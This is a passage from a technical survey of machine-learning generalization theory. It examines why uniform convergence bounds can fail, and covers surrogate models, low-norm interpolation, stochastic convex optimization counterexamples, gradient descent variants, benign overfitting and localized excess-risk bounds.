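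Plots of the decision boundary suggest why. Near a training point, the boundary bends away far enough to put the nearby part of the other sphere on the wrong side. The moved point is only 0.1 away from the original, so it lands in that region. A new test point almost never lands there, because in 1,000 dimensions even the nearest of 65,536 random training points is typically more than 1 away.

The experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem because it relies on trained networks and not on a formula for what training returns. But it does show that the mechanism requires neither noise coordinates nor more input dimensions than examples. The paper does derive such a formula for another example, an infinitely wide network with exponential activations and frozen hidden weights.

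### Bounding a surrogate model

In the linear example, setting w₂ to zero leaves a classifier with only a few weights, a small population risk and an informative bound. The theorem implies that no uniform bound can carry this guarantee back to the original classifier. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, propose to make that last step by other means. For any surrogate model q, which may depend on the sample and may be randomized, the expected gap of the trained model h splits into three parts:

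E[R(h) − R_n(h)] = E[R(h) − R(q)] + E[R(q) − R_n(q)] + E[R_n(q) − R_n(h)].

Uniform convergence only has to control E[R(q) − R_n(q)], the expected gap between the surrogate's risk and its training error. Choosing a q that fits the training data less closely than h does increases the training error, but it can make this gap small for every possible surrogate at once.

Their main application is linear regression with more features than examples and label noise of variance σ². Many weight vectors fit the noisy labels exactly, and the algorithm returns the shortest, called the minimum-norm interpolator. Under suitable conditions its population risk approaches σ², the lowest possible for any model, even though it has fitted the noise. This is called benign overfitting. The interpolator's training error is zero, so its true gap also approaches σ². Negrea and colleagues show that restricting the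 expected two-sided uniform bound to any collection of samples with probability above 2/3 cannot bring it down to 1.5σ² in the limit.

As a surrogate they take the shortest weight vector that fits the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. It misses each noisy label by exactly the noise, so its training error is about σ². Its population risk is also about σ², and uniform convergence holds over all such surrogates. The remaining step is to show that the interpolator's risk is close to the surrogate's, in other words that fitting the noise did little harm. For this they borrow a lemma from the earlier direct analysis by Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler. Uniform convergence therefore does part of the work, but the explanation of why memorized noise is harmless comes from elsewhere. (After Tsigler found an error, Negrea and colleagues restated the result under the same conditions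 as the direct analysis. They had first claimed slightly weaker ones.)

A second example has no label noise. The inputs are random 40-bit strings, and the label indicates whether at most half of the bits are 1. The learned classifier is wrong only on strings obtained by flipping every bit of a training input, so with 1,000 training examples its population risk is at most about one in a billion. The two-sided bound over all such classifiers is still almost 1, because the classifier trained on the flipped strings misclassifies the entire original sample.

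The surrogate here discards the first k bits of each training input and redraws them at random each time it classifies an input. This spreads its errors so thinly that no sample can include them all. The theorem bounds the original classifier's expected gap by about 0.007 when k is 20, but by 8.9 when k is 10, which is vacuous.

Negrea and colleagues point out that using a surrogate can be circular. A surrogate that does not depend on the sample at all is a single fixed distribution over models. It satisfies uniform convergence trivially, but its training error is then just the quantity one wanted to bound. If the surrogate instead keeps all the information in the sample, it is the original model. A useful surrogate keeps only some of that information, and in both of their examples they found one using an explicit formula for the trained model.

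### Bounds over models with zero training error

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, keep the original model but change the set of models counted. They study a regression problem with a fixed number of signal features, which determine the label up to noise of variance σ², and irrelevant "junk" features whose number goes to infinity. The total variance of the junk features, λ, may grow with n, but more slowly. The minimum-norm interpolator fits the label noise with the junk features and is still consistent, meaning that its excess risk tends to zero as n grows.

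A norm ball just large enough to contain this interpolator gives no useful bound. The interpolator's squared norm grows like σ²n/λ, while the mismatch between the sample and true covariance matrices shrinks only like √(λ/n). The largest gap in the ball grows like their product, σ²√(n/λ), which tends to infinity.

Restricting the set to models that the algorithm finds makes the bound finite but still too large. To prove consistency, the bound would have to approach the true gap, σ², but Zhou and colleagues show that it stays at or above 3σ². This is easiest to see when there are no signal features and the labels are pure noise. If we flip the sign of every input and train on the result, the model outputs the correct label y on each flipped input, so it outputs −y on the original input. Its error on the original inputs is therefore 2y, with a mean square of 4σ², while its population risk is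 σ², which leaves a gap of 3σ². The same lower bound applies to many other interpolating methods, including the one that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

They then ask for uniform convergence only over models that have zero error on the actual sample and a norm at most α times that of the minimum-norm interpolator. This excludes the model trained on the flipped inputs, which has a training error of 4σ². The set now depends on the sample, but learning theory has used such sets since Valiant's 1984 work on learning without label noise.

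Over this set, the largest population risk converges to exactly α²σ². To see where this comes from, let κ be the largest variance of an input along any unit direction in which one can move the weights without changing a single training prediction. Spending extra length in that direction raises the risk and leaves the training error at zero. With B for the maximum length and ŵ for the minimum-norm interpolator,

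largest risk ≈ R(ŵ) + κ(B² − ‖ŵ‖²) ≈ σ² + (λ/n)(α² − 1)(σ²n/λ) = α²σ².

An interpolator whose norm is 10% larger than the minimum therefore has a risk of at most 1.21σ² in the limit. This bound requires both low norm and interpolation, because low-norm models can have very large gaps between training error and risk, and interpolators of unlimited norm can have very large risk.

When α = 1, the set contains only the minimum-norm interpolator, so a uniform bound over the set is just a statement of that model's risk. To prove consistency without assuming it, Zhou and colleagues start from the interpolator with the lowest population risk, which a learner could compute only if it knew the distribution. Its expected risk is σ²(p − 1)/(p − 1 − n) for p features and n examples, or 1.01σ² with 100 examples and 10,101 features. They prove that every interpolator whose norm is no larger than this one's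 also has a risk close to σ² in the limit, and these include the minimum-norm interpolator by definition.

Constants matter in this kind of argument because a bound of twice the true risk, though usually excellent, could not show that the risk approaches σ². An older general theorem by Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari implies a bound of almost the right form, but its leading factor is 200,000 log³ n, and consistency requires a factor of 1.

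### Gaussian regression and random features

Zhou and colleagues' problem is rather special, because the number of junk features goes to infinity while n stays fixed. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, remove that restriction for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. They measure a set of weight vectors by its Gaussian width, which is how far the set extends, on average, in a random Gaussian direction. For weights of length at most B, their theorem implies that with high probability every model with zero training error satisfies

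R(w) ≤ (1 + γ) · B² · E‖x‖² / n,

where γ shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4). They separately prove that the squared length of the minimum-norm interpolator is about σ²n/E‖x‖² when the signal is small in comparison. Substituting this for B² cancels everything except σ². A more careful version, which treats a few directions of large variance separately, recovers the consistency result of the direct analysis and slightly widens its conditions. The theorem also holds for other sets, and gave new consistency results for the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

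The guarantee applies to finite samples, but the constant in the proof may be as large as 66. With that value, the theorem gives no bound at 95% confidence unless there are at least 13,000 examples. The proof also assumes Gaussian inputs. Koehler and colleagues know of no reason why the bound should fail for other data, but leave the question open.

In *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, Yang, Bai and Mei (2021) study a model closer to a neural network. Its hidden layer has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. The paper derives exact formulas for the largest gap in a norm ball, the largest risk among the interpolators in that ball, and the risk of the minimum-norm interpolator. The table gives the rates for a very wide hidden layer, where n is the number of examples per input dimension. With label noise,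 the rates describe how far each quantity exceeds the noise level.

| Quantity | Without label noise | With label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in the norm ball | n^(−1/2) | n^(1/2) |
| Largest risk among interpolators in the ball | n^(−1) | constant |
| Risk of the minimum-norm interpolator | n^(−2) | n^(−1) |

Without noise, every quantity goes to zero, but at different rates. With 100 times the data, the norm-ball bound falls by a factor of 10, the bound over interpolators by 100, and the actual risk by 10,000. With noise, the squared length needed to fit the labels grows in proportion to n, and the norm-ball bound grows without limit. The bound over interpolators stays finite but never approaches the noise level, so it cannot be used to prove consistency.

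Some of that shortfall comes from the size of the ball, whose squared radius in their plots is 1.5 times the minimum. In Zhou and colleagues' linear problem, the same ratio would leave a worst-case risk of 1.5σ² no matter how large n became. Yang and colleagues obtained the rates by fitting straight lines to numerical values of their formulas on a logarithmic scale. The formulas rest on some assumptions about random matrices that Yang and colleagues did not prove.

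### Bounds that use only the norm or the margin

Other negative results concern bounds that a practitioner could compute from the trained model. In *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020), Bartlett and Long show that any bound of a common type must sometimes be very loose for the minimum-norm interpolator. Koehler and colleagues explain why this is consistent with the results on interpolators. The bounds that Bartlett and Long rule out limit the excess risk using only the trained model and the sample size, without the training error or the level of label noise. A bound over interpolators uses the zero training error, and it limits the gap, which includes the noise. In practice, a small norm therefore means little unless one also knows how well the model fits the data.

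Glasgow and colleagues prove a related result for classification in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022). They consider bounds of the form G/γ^p, where γ is the margin on the training data and p is a whole number. The spectral-norm bounds for networks divide by the margin in a similar way. The result applies to a family of linear problems with many more dimensions than examples. If such a bound is valid both for the given distribution and for a companion distribution constructed from it, then with probability close to one half its value stays above a fixed constant, even for the classifier with the largest possible margin. Collecting more data does not remove this limit if the number of dimensions grows in proportion.

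### One-sided and two-sided bounds

The models that make the tightest bound fail have a low population risk but a high error on some other sample S. On that sample, R(h) − R_S(h) is close to −1. This is harmless because ruling out overfitting only requires that R(h) is not much larger than R_S(h). The proof of the classical excess-risk theorem also needs only this one-sided bound to hold for the whole class. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their argument requires the absolute value of the difference and would not apply to a one-sided bound.

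No argument of this type could rule out a small one-sided bound for an algorithm with low risk. Zhou and colleagues note that if an algorithm has a population risk of at most ε on all but a fraction δ of samples, T can be the set of samples where this holds. Every model in H_T then has a risk of at most ε. Since training error is never negative, R(h) − R_S(h) is at most ε for every such model on every sample. In the linear example this gives a one-sided bound of about 0.00004. But choosing T this way requires knowing in advance that the risk is small, so the bound doesn't explain why it is small. It is still an open question whether anyone can prove a one-sided bound first and deduce the low risk from it.

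This is hard to do with the usual tools. Rademacher complexity treats both directions alike because its random signs are equally likely to be plus or minus, and 2 Rad_n bounds the largest deviation in either direction. In the linear example with δ = 0.05, the harmless deviations alone make the complexity of H_T at least 0.47, close to its maximum of 1/2. PAC-Bayes bounds limit the risk of a randomized model by its divergence from a prior fixed before the data are seen. Nagarajan and Kolter show that these bounds are also nearly vacuous in these examples, even though they look one-sided.

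For norm balls, Zhou and colleagues conjectured that the largest value of R(w) − R_n(w) in the ball also tends to infinity, and Ebtekar and colleagues proved this in 2026 for problems with at least one signal feature. Zhou and colleagues had already shown that this one-sided gap is at least about ρ(‖ŵ‖ − ‖w*‖)², where w* is the true weight vector and ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix minus the sample covariance matrix. A large ρ means that some combination of features varies much less in the sample than in the true distribution.

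The proof builds such a combination by pairing one signal direction with the junk direction that has the strongest negative correlation with it in this sample. The true correlation is zero, so the sample understates the variance of their sum. Restricted to these two directions, the difference between the covariance matrices has off-diagonal entries of about √(λ/n) and diagonal entries that are close to zero on average, so ρ is at least about √(λ/n). Multiplying this by a squared length of σ²n/λ gives σ²√(n/λ), the same growth as in the two-sided case. With n = 10,000 and λ = 100, that is roughly 10σ² for a model whose true risk is close to σ².

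Yang and colleagues had already defined their norm-ball quantity as one-sided, so its growth with noisy labels supports the same conclusion for random features. Ebtekar and colleagues also cite older examples from classification with many classes and from estimating means with incomplete data, where learning succeeds although one-sided uniform convergence fails.

### What survives on each side

The case against uniform convergence is strongest for two-sided bounds over any set fixed before seeing the data, and for norm balls in noisy regression, where one-sided bounds also fail. It is less certain how far the case extends to deep learning. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds a function that is simple on a large scale but has tiny fluctuations around the training points, which would make a uniform bound useless without affecting the test error. But their argument requires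 a way to turn a training set into an equally likely one that the learned function misclassifies entirely. Reversing Gaussian noise or swapping spheres does this, but it is unclear what would do it for photographs. They also leave open whether uniform convergence could work for training with explicit regularization.

The exact results behind this defence are for linear models, mostly with Gaussian inputs. They rely on knowing which directions in weight space leave the training predictions unchanged and how much risk each one adds. Deep networks have no comparably simple description, and many are not trained to zero loss. Zhou and colleagues call models with small but nonzero training loss the natural next case. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, suggests that future work might either modify uniform convergence or replace it with new tools.

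## Is non-convexity the cause of the failure?

Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier has a vacuous uniform bound even though its training objective is linear in the weights and therefore convex. So a bound can be vacuous without non-convexity, which people often blame for the vacuous bounds of neural networks. A cleaner test is to make every loss convex and check whether the bounds improve.

The usual setting for this test is stochastic convex optimization. The learner chooses a d-dimensional weight vector w of length at most 1. For each example z, the loss ℓ(w, z) is convex in w and Lipschitz, meaning its slope never exceeds a fixed constant. The training objective R_n(w) is an average of these losses, so it is also convex, and gradient descent with small enough steps gets as close to its minimum as we like.

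### Coordinates that the sample never tests

Let each example be a list of d fair coin flips z_1, …, z_d, each equal to 0 or 1, and let the loss be

ℓ(w, z) = Σ z_i w_i².

Coordinate i does not affect the loss on an example with z_i = 0. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) introduced this kind of problem with the square root of the sum as the loss, and *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (Amir, Koren and Livni, 2021) gives the simpler version with plain squares. Each coordinate counts with probability 1/2, so the risk is R(w) = ½‖w‖². The minimum risk is 0, at w = 0, and the maximum is 1/2, at every vector of length 1.

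Suppose n = 10 and d = 10,000. Each coordinate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being zero in all ten examples, so we expect about ten such coordinates. The unit vector along any of them has zero training loss, so it is an ERM, but its risk is 1/2, the highest in the class. Any uniform bound must therefore be at least 1/2, which makes it vacuous. The large deviations in the linear classifier were harmless, but here the risk is far above the training loss, so a one-sided bound fails too.

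With 20 examples, the expected number of untested coordinates falls to 0.01 and the problem disappears. For the problem to persist, d has to double with every extra example, reaching about 10^30 coordinates for a sample of 100. In infinitely many dimensions, no finite sample is large enough to eliminate it.

In this example, w = 0 is also an ERM, and gradient descent starting there would never leave. To rule this out, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add 0.01 · Σ 2^(−i) (w_i − 1)² to the loss in the infinite-dimensional version. This term pulls every coordinate gently toward 1. The rest of the loss counteracts the pull only on tested coordinates, so the minimizer lies on the edge of the ball. The ERM is now unique, and its risk is at least 1/2, while w = 0 has a risk of 0.01.

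This version is fragile, though. With ten examples, the first untested coordinate is on average about 1,000 places down the list, where the pull has a weight of about 0.01 × 2^(−1000). Setting all untested coordinates to zero would raise the training loss by an amount far below numerical precision and give a nearly optimal model.

### A penalty restores learning without uniform convergence

Adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training objective solves the problem. With λ = 0.03, the value of that untested coordinate at the minimum drops below 10^(−300). The remedy also works when the best model is not at zero. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that for any convex loss with slope at most 1, the minimizer of the penalized objective satisfies

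expected excess risk ≤ 4(1 + λ)²/(λn) + λ/2.

The λ/2 term accounts for the error from biasing the answer toward zero. The other term is small because the penalty limits how far the minimizer can move when one training example changes, which is a form of algorithmic stability. With n = 10,000 and λ = 0.03, the bound is about 0.029 in any number of dimensions. Choosing λ proportional to 1/√n makes the bound shrink at the same rate.

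The common explanation that such a penalty restricts the class to a smaller ball, in which uniform convergence holds, fails here. The unit vector along an untested coordinate has a penalized training loss of λ/2 and a penalized risk of 1/2 + λ/2, so the gap is still 1/2. In a ball of radius r, the largest gap is at least r²/2, however much data there is. No single radius suits every distribution, either. In the general form of the problem, the best w can lie anywhere in the ball, so r must shrink to zero for some distributions and stay at 1 for others.

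### From exponential to linear dimension

The unseen-coordinate example needs exponentially many dimensions because it uses a separate axis for each possible mistake. *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) instead uses directions that are only roughly perpendicular. A d-dimensional space contains at least 2^(d/6) unit vectors whose pairwise dot products are at most 1/2, which gives at least 2^100 directions when d = 600.

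Each example is now a random list V that includes each direction with probability 1/2, and the loss is

ℓ(w, V) = max( 1/2, largest value of v·w over v in V ).

This loss is the maximum of linear functions and a constant, so it is convex. If w equals one of the directions, the loss is 1 when that direction is on the list and 1/2 when it is not, so its risk is 3/4. The risk at w = 0 is 1/2, the lowest possible. With 100 examples, a given direction is missing from every list with probability 2^(−100), but there are 2^100 directions, so the chance that at least one is missing from every list is about 63%. Any such direction is an ERM with an excess risk of 1/4. This construction needs 600 dimensions, while the earlier example needed 10^30.

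The same construction gives a lower bound on uniform convergence when n is larger than d. Each direction appears on about half of the lists. The probability that a particular direction is under-represented by a fraction ε is at least 2^(−cnε²) for some constant c, and there are 2^(d/6) independent chances of this. Some direction will therefore be off by about √(d/n), which makes the largest gap in the class at least of that order. Feldman also shows that ERMs can still fail when the loss is smooth, with an excess risk of 1/128, and when the loss can be computed quickly.

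ERMs do somewhat better than this uniform bound. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff proved in 2023 that the excess risk of any ERM is at most of order d/n + 1/√n, up to logarithms. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, this gives 0.02, compared with 0.1 from the uniform bound. But both bounds are vacuous once d reaches n.

### One pass of stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent avoids this dependence on d if it uses each example only once. Start at w_1 = 0. At step t, take the gradient g_t of the loss on example t, move a distance η‖g_t‖ against it, and project back onto the ball if necessary. If the slope is at most 1, the squared distance to the best model w* satisfies

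‖w_(t+1) − w*‖² ≤ ‖w_t − w*‖² − 2η g_t·(w_t − w*) + η².

The starting distance is at most 1. Adding up the n inequalities and setting η = 1/√n shows that g_t·(w_t − w*) is at most 1/√n on average over the steps. Since example t had no influence on w_t, the expected value of g_t is the gradient of the population risk at w_t. Convexity then gives

R(w_t) − R(w*) ≤ ∇R(w_t)·(w_t − w*),

so the average of the iterates has an expected excess risk of at most 1/√n. With 10,000 examples this is 0.01, whether the model has ten parameters or ten billion.

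The dimension does not appear because the proof does not compare training loss with population risk. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, note that some ERMs have an error √d times that of stochastic gradient descent. They say the difference arises because uniform bounds largely ignore how the chosen model depends on the data.

Even the trained model's generalization gap can fail to explain its low population risk. In *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients*, Schliserman, Sherman and Koren (2024) construct a problem in about n² dimensions where one pass over the data gives the best possible rate for population risk but leaves the training loss a constant amount above its minimum. The model does worse on its training examples than on new ones. When excess risk is split into generalization gap and optimization error, both terms are large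 and they cancel. Bounding them separately can't capture this cancellation.

### Reusing the data

Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient on the whole training set at every step. It seems like a more careful version of the stochastic method, but its worst case is worse. Amir and colleagues show that after T steps of size η, its excess risk can be of order

η√T + 1/(ηT).

The 1/(ηT) term is ordinary optimization error, which falls with more training. The η√T term comes from overfitting, since T steps of length η in perpendicular directions move w a distance of η√T. With the usual choice η = 1/√T, this distance is 1 for every T.

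The construction directs those steps toward a bad model by using the first full-batch gradient, which depends on every example. The first iterate can therefore encode the entire sample in tiny changes to the weights. A kink in the loss then uses this encoding to produce a series of steps toward a direction that the sample leaves out. One-pass stochastic gradient descent can't follow this path, because its steps would have to depend on which directions later examples leave out.

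Full-batch descent can still learn if its steps are small enough. Ignoring constants, 10,000 examples suffice for an excess risk of 0.01 with step size η = 10^(−6) and 100 million steps. This takes 10^12 gradient evaluations, compared with 10,000 for the one-pass method.

The original proof by Amir and colleagues again needed a dimension exponential in n. Schliserman and colleagues reduced this to about n². In *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Livni (2024) reduced it to a constant times n and also showed that, with common settings, gradient descent is no better in the worst case than the worst ERM.

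| Quantity | Order of magnitude | n = 10,000, d = 100 | n = 10,000, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in the ball | √(d/n) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Excess risk of the worst ERM | d/n + 1/√n | 0.02 | 1 |
| Excess risk of full-batch gradient descent, common settings | d/n + 1/√n | 0.02 | 1 |
| Excess risk of penalized ERM | 1/√n | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Excess risk of one-pass stochastic gradient descent | 1/√n | 0.01 | 0.01 |

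These figures omit constants and logarithms, and the constants in the lower bounds can be very small. In Livni's theorem, the lower bound on gradient descent's excess risk is at most 1/139,264, for a loss with slope up to 4. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that improves with n alone, but it does not show that the overfitting would be large enough to notice.

In practice, most people train for several passes. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, prove that a single extra pass can destroy the guarantee. With η = 1/√n, the excess risk is of order 1/√n after the first pass but can be a constant after the second. By the end of the first pass the weights can encode the whole sample, so the same kind of worst-case construction that works against full-batch descent works from then on.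 From the end of the second pass up to about n passes, the method's worst-case excess risk is also η√T + 1/(ηT), where T is the total number of steps. With the best step size for two passes over 10,000 examples, each term is about 0.08. Reducing each to 0.01 takes about 10,000 passes. If the method draws examples at random with replacement, the same rate applies after about n log n steps, by which time it has probably seen every example.

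### When every minimizer is bad

In Feldman's problem, w = 0 is an ERM that generalizes well, so one might hope that a typical minimizer generalizes even if the worst does not. Some researchers have suggested that this explains why large networks succeed. Feldman left open whether a problem in linear dimension could have a unique minimizer that generalizes poorly.

Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, construct a convex problem in 6n dimensions on which every ERM can fail. They split the weights into two blocks. A linear term makes one block of the minimizer encode which examples were in the sample, and a convex function linking the blocks pulls the other block toward the direction in Feldman's construction that those examples miss. Tilting the loss at random does not work, because linear losses converge uniformly and a random tilt can't reliably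 favour the direction the sample misses.

The result also covers every model whose training loss is within a constant times n^(−3/2) of the minimum. For n = 10,000 that is about 10^(−6), so this failure, unlike the one with the 2^(−i) weights, does not require extremely precise optimization. Penalized ERM stops about 1/√n, or 0.01, above the minimum and generalizes well. Burla and Livni leave open what happens between those two levels. They also show that gradient descent on this kind of problem overfits if it runs long enough for ηT to reach n^(3/2), even when η√T is small, so a guarantee of reaching the global minimum is a disadvantage here.

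All of these are worst-case constructions, and more familiar convex problems behave better. In linear and logistic regression, the loss depends on w only through the linear prediction w·x. Amir, Livni and Srebro (2022) show in *Thinking Outside the Ball* that, for such losses, gradient descent with early stopping reaches an excess risk of ε with about 1/ε² examples and as many steps. Their proof uses uniform convergence over a ball that depends on the data distribution. Smoothness also helps gradient descent, although it does not prevent ERMs from failing in general. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave the smooth case of their multi-pass result open.

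### A non-convex problem with a small uniform bound

Consider a model with one weight w between 0 and 1. Each example is a number z drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and the loss is

ℓ(w, z) = w/2 + (1 + sin(200w + z))/4.

The population risk has more than 30 separate local minima. The lowest is near w = 0.02, with a risk of about 0.05, and the risk at the others rises steadily as w increases. Gradient descent with small steps from w = 0.9 settles at a risk of about 0.49.

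The uniform bound is nevertheless small. With n = 10,000, the finite-class bound limits the gap between training and population risk to 0.0276 at 100,001 evenly spaced points on the interval simultaneously, with 95% confidence. Every w is within 0.000005 of one of these points, and the slope of the loss is at most 50.5, so moving to the nearest point changes the gap by at most 0.0005. The gap is therefore at most 0.029 for every w. The ERM has an excess risk of at most 0.058, compared with about 0.44 for the model that gradient descent finds.

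With ten weights and a loss that averages ten such terms, the grid has about 10^50 points. The bound rises to only 0.08, but searching the grid for the ERM is no longer feasible.

The same argument works for any Lipschitz loss. Feldman states the general result, which does not assume convexity and says that the largest gap over the unit ball is at most of order √(d/n), up to logarithms. The lower bound from the convex construction has the same order. In the worst case, then, convexity makes almost no difference to uniform convergence over this ball, and the gap depends on the ratio of dimensions to examples.

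The limit on the slope matters too. Feldman describes a convex problem on a two-dimensional disc, with losses between 0 and 1, in which ERMs can fail at any sample size. The losses are flat except for steep ramps near many points on the edge of the disc, and each example switches on a random half of the ramps. For any sample size n, with enough ramps, there is probably one that no example in the sample switches on. Non-convexity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a vacuous uniform bound.

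### What non-convexity takes away

Non-convexity does undermine the guarantees that held where uniform convergence failed. The one-pass proof requires ∇R(w_t)·(w_t − w*) to be at least as large as the excess risk. In the wavy example at w = 0.9, the slope of the risk is about −25 and w* lies 0.88 to the left. The product is therefore about −22, while the excess risk is positive. Gradient descent moves away from w* at this point, and fresh data at every step would not correct this. The same inequality is also used to prove that gradient descent on a convex objective approaches the lowest training loss. Without it, the optimization error can stay large however long training runs.

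Without convexity, the penalty also no longer keeps the minimizer stable. Adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to a convex loss gives a single minimum that moves only slightly when one example changes. But if the loss has many deep valleys, a small penalty leaves most of them in place. If two distant valleys have almost the same training loss, replacing one example can change which is lower, and the minimizer then jumps from one to the other. A penalty strong enough to make the objective convex would remove the extra valleys, but it could also pull the minimizer far from any good model.

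## What can an excess-risk bound show that a uniform bound cannot?

Suppose that in a two-label problem, one label in five is wrong at random, in both the training data and new data. No model can then have a population risk below 0.2. Suppose also that a model predicts the true label everywhere except at the mislabelled training inputs, where it repeats the wrong label. If new inputs almost never coincide with training inputs, its population risk is 0.2, the lowest possible, so its excess risk is 0. Its training error is also 0, so its generalization gap is 0.2.

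If a class contains such models for every sample, no uniform bound over it can fall below 0.2, however large the sample. The classical theorem then bounds the excess risk by 0.4 at best. In the three-bracket decomposition from the start, the excess risk of this model is

[R(h) − R_n(h)] + [R_n(h) − R_n(h*)] + [R_n(h*) − R(h*)] ≈ 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.

The classical proof replaces the middle bracket with zero, which discards the −0.2 that cancels the gap. A direct bound on the excess risk can keep that −0.2.

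### When fitting noise does no harm

The minimum-norm interpolator in linear regression can behave in the same way, which is the benign overfitting discussed earlier. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when this happens. The proof uses an explicit formula for the trained weights, so it does not need to compare training loss with population risk.

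The answer depends on how the variance of the inputs is spread over directions. Let λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions. Set aside the k largest. Two "effective ranks" then measure how many directions remain and how evenly they share the remaining variance:

r_k = ( Σ_{i>k} λ_i ) / λ_{k+1},  R_k = ( Σ_{i>k} λ_i )² / Σ_{i>k} λ_i².

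If p directions remain and have equal variances, both ranks equal p. If one of them dominates, both are close to 1. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. When k* is small compared with n, label noise of variance σ² adds

σ² ( k*/n + n/R_{k*} )

to the excess risk, up to constant factors. This is a lower bound as well as an upper bound, so no better analysis could remove either term. If k* is not small compared with n, the excess risk is at least a constant fraction of σ².

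The term k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients from n examples. The other term is the error from fitting the label noise using the remaining low-variance directions. Let s be the total variance in these directions. Within them, each training input has a squared length of about s and is nearly perpendicular to the others. To fit a noise value ξ in one label, the interpolator can add ξ/s times that input's component in these directions to the weights. This changes the prediction for that example by ξ and hardly affects the other training examples. On a new input, it causes a random error with variance σ² Σλ_i²/s², which is σ²/R_{k*}. Summing this variance over the n examples gives σ²n/R_{k*}.

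For example, suppose n = 10,000, with 10 directions of variance 1 and a million directions of variance 0.0001. Then k*/n is 0.001 and n/R_{k*} is 0.01, so, ignoring constants, the noise adds about 1% of its variance to the risk. With only 20,000 low-variance directions, n/R_{k*} would be 0.5, and the noise would add about half its variance.

The small directions also absorb some of the signal. They act like a penalty of strength s on the large coefficients, multiplying each by about n/(n + s). Here s = 100, so the shrinkage is about 1%. When r_0 is below n, the theorem bounds the resulting error by a constant times ‖w*‖²λ_1√(r_0/n), where w* is the best weight vector. This bound is conservative, since √(r_0/n) is about 0.1 in the example. But it does reflect a real tension, because the small directions must be numerous enough to absorb the noise while their total variance stays small compared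 with n.

For a fixed distribution with infinitely many dimensions, few eigenvalue patterns meet both requirements. Among eigenvalues of the form k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k+1), Bartlett, Long and colleagues show that overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. With λ_k = 1/k², for instance, r_k is about k, so k* is proportional to n and the effect of the noise does not vanish as n grows. With β = 2, both noise terms shrink only like 1/ln n, so halving them requires squaring the sample size. Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve when the dimension is finite and grows faster than n. The main eigenvalues can then decay exponentially, provided every direction also has a little extra variance. The total of this extra variance must be much smaller than n, but not exponentially small.

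How far this explains neural networks is less clear. Very wide networks in the neural tangent kernel regime are close to linear models with slowly decaying eigenvalues, but their features do not satisfy the theorem's assumption of independent underlying components. Even for linear models, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that when the interpolator minimizes the sum of its weights' absolute values, overfitting can be benign for Gaussian data but not for other data, and vice versa. For kernel methods, *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) reports a proof that smooth kernels cannot overfit benignly when the input dimension is fixed, while kernels with sharp spikes can. According to *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026), benign overfitting in nonlinear models is still much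 less understood.

### Comparing each model with the best one

Localization is a more general way to bound excess risk, and it applies to any ERM. It starts by replacing the loss of each model with its excess loss,

f_h(z) = ℓ(h, z) − ℓ(h*, z).

The excess risk of h is the population mean of f_h. If h is an ERM, the average of f_h over the training sample is at most zero, so the excess risk of h is at most the population mean of f_h minus that average.

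The difference between the losses of h and h* is small when h is close to h*, because the same examples tend to be hard for both models. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 1% of inputs. Their losses are equal on the other 99%, so with 10,000 examples the average difference in loss has a standard deviation of at most 0.001. If each classifier has an error rate of 20%, its training error has a standard deviation of 0.004. A uniform bound over the whole class has to allow for these larger fluctuations.

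Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher complexities*, built this observation into a general theorem. It requires a link between variance and excess risk, often called the Bernstein condition. For some constant B and every h in the class,

E f_h² ≤ B · ( R(h) − R(h*) ).

Under this condition, a model that is almost as good as h* must also make almost the same errors. The condition holds under random label noise if h* is the best possible classifier. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong. Where a model disagrees with h*, its error rate is 0.8 and that of h* is 0.2. The model's excess risk is therefore 0.6 times the probability of disagreement, so B = 1/0.6, or about 1.7. As the noise approaches 50%, B grows without limit.

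For squared loss, the condition follows from the convexity of the function class. Moving a fraction t of the way from h* to h changes the risk by

2t · E[(h − h*)(h* − y)] + t² · E(h − h*)².

In a convex class, every point along the way belongs to the class, so this change cannot be negative. For very small t the first term dominates, so E[(h − h*)(h* − y)] must be at least zero. Setting t = 1 then gives

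E(h − h*)² ≤ R(h) − R(h*).

If predictions are never off by more than 1, then |f_h| is at most 2|h − h*|, and the Bernstein condition holds with B = 4.

### Solving for the excess risk

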